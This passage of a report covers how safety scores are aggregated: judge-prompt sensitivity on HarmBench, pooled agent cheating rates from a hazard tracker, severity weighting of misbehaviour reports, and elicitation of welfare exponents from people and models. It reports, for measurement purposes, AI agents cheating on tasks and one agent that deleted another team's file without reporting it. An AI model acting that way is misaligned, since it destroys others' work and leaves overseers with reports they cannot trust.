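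ForbiddenQuestions' own set-up labelled about 97% of responses to its questions unsafe, because it counted almost any answer as a failure. JailbreakBench's set-up, which looks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the set-up moved the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did. The median standard deviations across models were 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

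The models at the ends of the ranking stayed roughly where they were. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models with their safety refusals deliberately disabled were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance moved across nine positions and one adapted for medicine moved across six. These rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions set-up, which gave nearly every model the same score.

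Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Some set-ups penalised a general explanation of how data breaches expose people, while others penalised only usable instructions. A single harm score therefore averages categories in which the benchmarks rank models similarly with categories in which they do not.

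*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the wording of the judge's prompt. Six models responded to 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses using 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
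| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 was the least safe with every prompt, but the order of some models in the middle changed. With one prompt, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8%. With another, GLM-5 had 15.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16.8%. When Zhang repeatedly drew random samples from the 400 requests, the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 84% of the samples.

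Zhang also says that MiniMax M2's place as the safest model is stable. The evidence for this is weaker, because the model's ranking relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in 51.5% of the samples. On the full set of requests, though, MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate, or tied for the lowest, with all 12 prompts.

Neither audit isolates the effect of the aggregate index. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the questions and the scoring set-up, and Zhang changed the judge's instructions. These changes alter the entries in the outcome vector before any formula combines them.

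HarmBench has 100 requests about copyright and 25 about harassment, so copyright has four times the weight in the pooled rate. Probably no one would choose that ratio on moral grounds. In Zhang's results, the harmful rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4.

Copyright alone could therefore change the pooled rate by 9.9 points, while the other six categories together could change it by at most 2.7. If all seven categories had equal weight, the largest possible change would fall from about 12.6 points to 8.2. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the judge's instructions comes from the number of copyright requests in the benchmark. Equal weights might also reorder the models, depending on each model's results by category.

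### How 25 scenarios become one cheating rate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a current example of a pooled rate. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated for each of 25 scenarios, then averages the 25 shares. It has published results for 20 models.

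*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Faisal describes the 62.8% as a share of scenarios, but it is an average over runs within scenarios. A share of the 25 scenarios would be a multiple of 4%.

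Agents that behave very differently can have the same average cheating rate. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average rate of 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario should avoid the first agent, but a company that does other work might prefer it. Reporting the share of scenarios in which an agent cheated at least once would distinguish the two, since that share would be 4% for the first agent and could reach 100% for the second.

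Even without the figures for each scenario, the averages limit how often each model could have cheated in its worst one. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rates in the 25 scenarios add up to about 20 percentage points, so it cannot have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 62.8% of runs in some scenario. Astra therefore ranks above Flash on the worst scenario as well as on the average.

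When models' average cheating rates are closer together, the averages don't show which model has the higher rate in its worst scenario. Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0% and Claude Fable 5.2 a rate of 4.1%. Fable could still have cheated every time in one scenario, while Neon's rate in its worst scenario could be as low as 8%. A buyer who cared most about the worst case could therefore have reason to rank Neon above Fable, reversing the published order.

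With figures for each scenario, readers could also change the weights. The 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments, so an environment with several scenarios affects the average more than an environment with one. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so readers can check whether one model does better in all 11. If it does, no positive weighting of the environments can reverse the order. But each variant of a scenario had only five repeats, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's overall rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Figures for single environments will be even less certain.

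The unit of counting matters in Gray Swan's other tests too. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse report the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. The models rank in the same order either way, but a regulator might care more about the gap between 51% and 95% than the gap between 1.4% and 5.7%.

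A cheating rate doesn't measure how much damage the cheating did. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That run adds as much to the rate as one in which an agent tampers with a score and harms nobody.

Adding severity would require a scale and weights. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* offers a four-level scale, from no real damage to irreversible or critical harm. The project collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and used a language model to label them. The last two columns of the table, calculated for this report, show how much each level would contribute to total harm under two sets of weights.

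| Severity | Reports | Share of reports | Share of harm with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 | Share of harm with weights 0, 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Minor | 1,373 | 38.1% | 46.2% | 7.0% |
| Significant | 618 | 17.1% | 41.6% | 31.4% |
| Severe | 121 | 3.4% | 12.2% | 61.6% |

Minor incidents account for nearly half the harm under the first set of weights, while severe incidents, which are only 3.4% of the reports, account for most of it under the second. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the shares can't be used to tell how severe agents' failures usually are. Most of the reports are also about behaviour other than cheating.

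A tracker could avoid fixing the weights by publishing a separate rate for each level of severity. If one model had a lower rate than another of severe cheating, of at least significant cheating, and so on down the scale, it would rank better under any weights that rise with severity. If the rates conflicted, readers could still use the pooled figures to work out how much average severity would have to differ to change the order. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's average incident would have to be more than 78 times as harmful for its total harm to be higher. Gemini 4 Neon cheated only about twice as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so their totals would be about equal if Claude's average incident were twice as harmful.

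## Studies of which index people and language models prefer

Axioms narrow the choice of index but do not specify the exponent. A developer could try to determine it by asking people or a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then finding which index fits their answers.

### Finding an exponent from paired choices

*AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) presents a search procedure for doing this with harms. The procedure assumes the chooser ranks outcomes by malfare, the power mean of harms, with some exponent p of at least 1.

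Suppose one option does harm of size 2 to each of six people, and another does harm of size 5 to one of them and none to the rest. The first scores 2 at every p. The second scores less than 2 at p = 1, but its score rises with p and passes 2 at about p = 1.96. Preferring to spread the harm therefore rules out every exponent below about 1.96, preferring to concentrate it rules out every exponent above that, and the next question depends on which option the person prefers.

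| Harm to each of six people, compared with 5 to one | Preferring to spread the harm implies | Preferring to concentrate it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p above 1.11 | p below 1.11 |
| 2 | p above 1.96 | p below 1.96 |
| 3 | p above 3.51 | p below 3.51 |

A person who would spread a harm of 2 but not a harm of 3 has an exponent between 1.96 and 3.51. Becquey and colleagues keep dividing the remaining range by asking more questions, until any two exponents in it would give almost the same scores. They needed ten questions or fewer on average, and never more than 25.

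Becquey and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, and the result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models ended close to average harm when the search started at p = 1. When it started from the other end, where only the largest harm counts, they tended to be more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were going along with the position that the first questions seemed to imply. Llama 4 was more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

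A search of this kind always returns a number, even if the chooser has no stable exponent, because each answer permanently rules out part of the range. Running the search from both ends is an easy way to test whether the number reflects a stable exponent, and these models failed that test. The experiments covered only harms, so they don't show how models distribute benefits.

### How models and people divide goods

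Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each problem is to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes with a little money, among people who value them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

An example from the paper has three goods and two people. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

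| Criterion | First person gets | Second person gets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Envy-freeness | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Highest minimum | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Highest sum | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Nash welfare, like the sum, is higher for the 80/40 allocation, since 80 × 40 is more than 45 × 65. The equal and envy-free allocations each leave one good unused, and the equal one gives both people less than the allocation with the highest minimum.

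People and models differed most over equality. The table shows how often they proposed the perfectly equal allocation in two of the ten problems.

| Problem | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth (goods only) | 32.6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seventh (goods and money) | 55.1% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In the seventh problem, giving each of three people one good leaves them with 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left to hand out. Giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, which is also the highest possible minimum. The highest possible sum is only slightly larger, 140 instead of 135, but reaching it leaves the first person with at most 5.

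The gap was smaller for envy-freeness. Across all ten problems, 43.8% of people's answers and 51.1% of Claude's were envy-free. The models seldom prioritised the minimum, and tended to choose an allocation with the highest minimum only if it was also envy-free.

A second experiment makes it doubtful that the models give equality as little weight as these results suggest. Hosseini and Khanna asked the models to pick the fairest allocation from a short menu, and in the sixth problem GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal one more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal allocation from any menu.

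GPT-4o and Claude apparently preferred equal allocations but did not find them. Both models explained that they gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces equality. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17% of its answers. The unequal results may partly reflect a lack of skill, as with the allocators on Shi and colleagues' leaderboard.

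Choices from a menu may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests used in economics and psychology, then had the models play three games in which private and group interests conflict. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. A developer who wants to know which index an agent follows would do better to infer it from the agent's behaviour in similar tasks than from a questionnaire.

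### Sum, product or minimum

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for every group. The first has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

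Each version of the experiment had 102 participants. When they saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers to scenarios like this one followed the product and 37 followed the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 followed the product. Participants also preferred the product's choice to the minimum's when the two conflicted. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did, but it often chose something else when the sum and product agreed, so it was probably not applying either rule.

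People also struggled when they saw the numbers without charts. Where the sum and product gave the same answer, 56 of 132 responses matched it, compared with 44 expected from guessing.

The support for Nash welfare also depends on measuring gains from zero. If each group started with $100 and the index multiplied the groups' final amounts, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million. The participants' answers about the same proposals would then count against Nash welfare.

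Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether people favour the total or the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies using a tree-harvesting game. Participants were in groups of four, and some members had better land than others. Each participant decided whether an AI assistant should harvest as many trees as possible or help the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew which land they had. The rest chose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for making people choose principles without knowing their own position.

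In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil. Many participants also stood by that choice when it stopped benefiting them. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen it behind the veil would choose it again after moving to better land, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the outcomes. The veil no longer had a significant effect. Sample size alone doesn't obviously explain this, because the study had 235 participants, about as many as the first study, which had found the largest effect. The wording of the options seems to have mattered as well as the outcomes.

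By contrast, Moore and colleagues cite experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which participants preferred the highest total to the highest minimum.

### Health surveys that produce an exponent

Health economists have estimated exponents for use in policy. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, told respondents that the richest fifth of Americans could expect 72 healthy years of life and the poorest fifth 58. Programme A would add 7 years for the richest and 3 for the poorest. Programme B would add 3 years for the richest, while its gain for the poorest fell from 8 years to 2 over seven questions. The point where a respondent switches from B to A indicates how much total health they would give up to help the poorest.

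Of 965 respondents, 440 gave answers consistent enough to classify.

| What the answers favour | Share of the 440 | Exponent p that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The richest fifth, even without a gain in total health | 32.7% | Above 1 |
| The highest total | 1.4% | 1 |
| Extra weight for the poorest fifth | 20.7% | Below 1 |
| The poorest fifth only | 4.3% | No lower limit (minimum) |
| A smaller gap, even if the poorest gain nothing from it | 40.9% | None |

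The median respondent had an Atkinson parameter of 9.1. This parameter equals 1 − p, so p is about −8.1. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) found a similar median of 10.95 among 244 people. Both results imply that a year of health for the poorest fifth is worth six to seven times as much as a year for the richest fifth.

The US figure is imprecise. The median respondent chose B when B offered the poorest 4 years, and A when B offered them 3. The first answer rules out exponents above about −5.2, but the second rules out nothing further, because A is then better for the richest and equally good for the poorest. Any exponent below about −5.2 therefore fits these answers, and −8.1 comes from assuming that the respondent would switch at the midpoint, 3.5 years.

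The median also describes few respondents. Only 8% of the 440 were in the same category as the median respondent, while 65% gave the same answer to all seven questions. Some of this 65% may hold extreme views, but Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that others may have clicked through quickly.

Estimates of inequality aversion vary with the method and with how the groups are described. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, found that eight reported aversion to health inequality, two reported none and five had mixed results. One study that gave the groups neutral labels estimated an Atkinson parameter between 5.76 and 7.63, while one that described them by social class or income estimated 28.9. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports values near zero for income inequality aversion when researchers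 ask how much waste people would accept in a transfer from rich to poor, and much larger values when people choose between whole distributions.

A developer also can't safely reuse an exponent from one setting in another. At p = −8.1, the poorest fifth gets only about seven times the weight because 58 and 72 are close together. If one person had 1 and another had 10, the same exponent would make a small gain for the first worth more than a billion times as much as the same gain for the second. Presumably few of the survey's respondents would endorse that weighting.

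### When aversion to inequality depends on the outcomes

A person's preferences may not fit any single exponent. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes someone who would rather have two people earn $50,000 each than have one earn $95,000 and the other $25,000. If all the incomes doubled, the same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each, because nobody would be poor. The first choice requires an exponent below about 0.12, and the second requires one above it. Every power mean ranks the doubled incomes in the same order as the originals, so none can fit both choices.

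Their main model goes in the opposite direction. It follows the medical practice of triage, in which doctors normally give priority to the sickest but switch in an emergency to the patients most likely to survive. In the simplest version, a policy's score v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

where the mean and minimum refer to patients' chances of survival. The score also sets the weight on the minimum, so the worst-off patient counts for more when things are going well.

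Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and 50 ventilators. A ventilator raises a weak patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and a strong patient's from 50% to 100%.

| Weak patients | Policy | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Score v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weak first | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10 | Strong first | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30 | Weak first | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30 | Strong first | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |

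The model treats the weak first when there are 10 of them and the strong first when there are 30. But this switch alone is poor evidence that aversion to inequality has changed. A planner who always gave the minimum a weight of 0.45 would make the same two choices, because treating the weak first means 4 fewer expected survivors in the first case and 12 fewer in the second. The income example is a better test, since both options change by the same proportion.

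Echenique and colleagues derive their model from axioms and did not survey anyone. They cite a 2025 study by Costa-Font and Cowell, which found that people's aversion to inequality falls as their income rises. This finding fits the income example better than the triage example. Echenique and colleagues also describe governments that gave the poorest students more priority during economic crises, so even the direction of the change seems to depend on the setting.

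### Whether a survey can settle the choice

The best argument for asking people is that it gives a developer a reason for its choice of index that others can examine. A company that picks an exponent privately imposes its own view on everyone its system affects. If it publishes the questions and answers, those people can see where the exponent came from and object to it. There is more reason to respect choices made behind a veil of ignorance, because participants could not tailor them to their own position and often stood by them afterwards.

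A widespread preference can still be a bad basis for policy. In the US health survey, 35% of the classified respondents chose Programme B even in the last question, where it was worse for both the richest and the poorest. A developer could reasonably refuse to build that preference into an index. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence like theirs "cannot conclusively settle the question", because the question is about what ought to happen. Similarly, a poll of ecologists could not conclusively settle which q to use, because it would show only what ecologists value.

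Combining people's answers also requires choosing how to aggregate them, which is the original problem again. The median gives an exponent of −8.1 for the US sample, but a third of the respondents favoured the richest fifth and would reject that exponent. Giving more weight to the respondents who would be most dissatisfied might lead to a different exponent, and the survey cannot determine which method of combining answers is fair.

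Even if everyone agreed on an index, developers might not have the data to apply it. Companies train language models partly on annotators' choices between two responses. Suppose a model answers two questions, and half the annotators dislike each answer. The sum is the same whether one half dislikes both answers or a different half dislikes each, but Nash welfare and the minimum are higher in the second case because everyone gets one answer they like. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which response is better under a more egalitarian index, but two can be enough under mild conditions.
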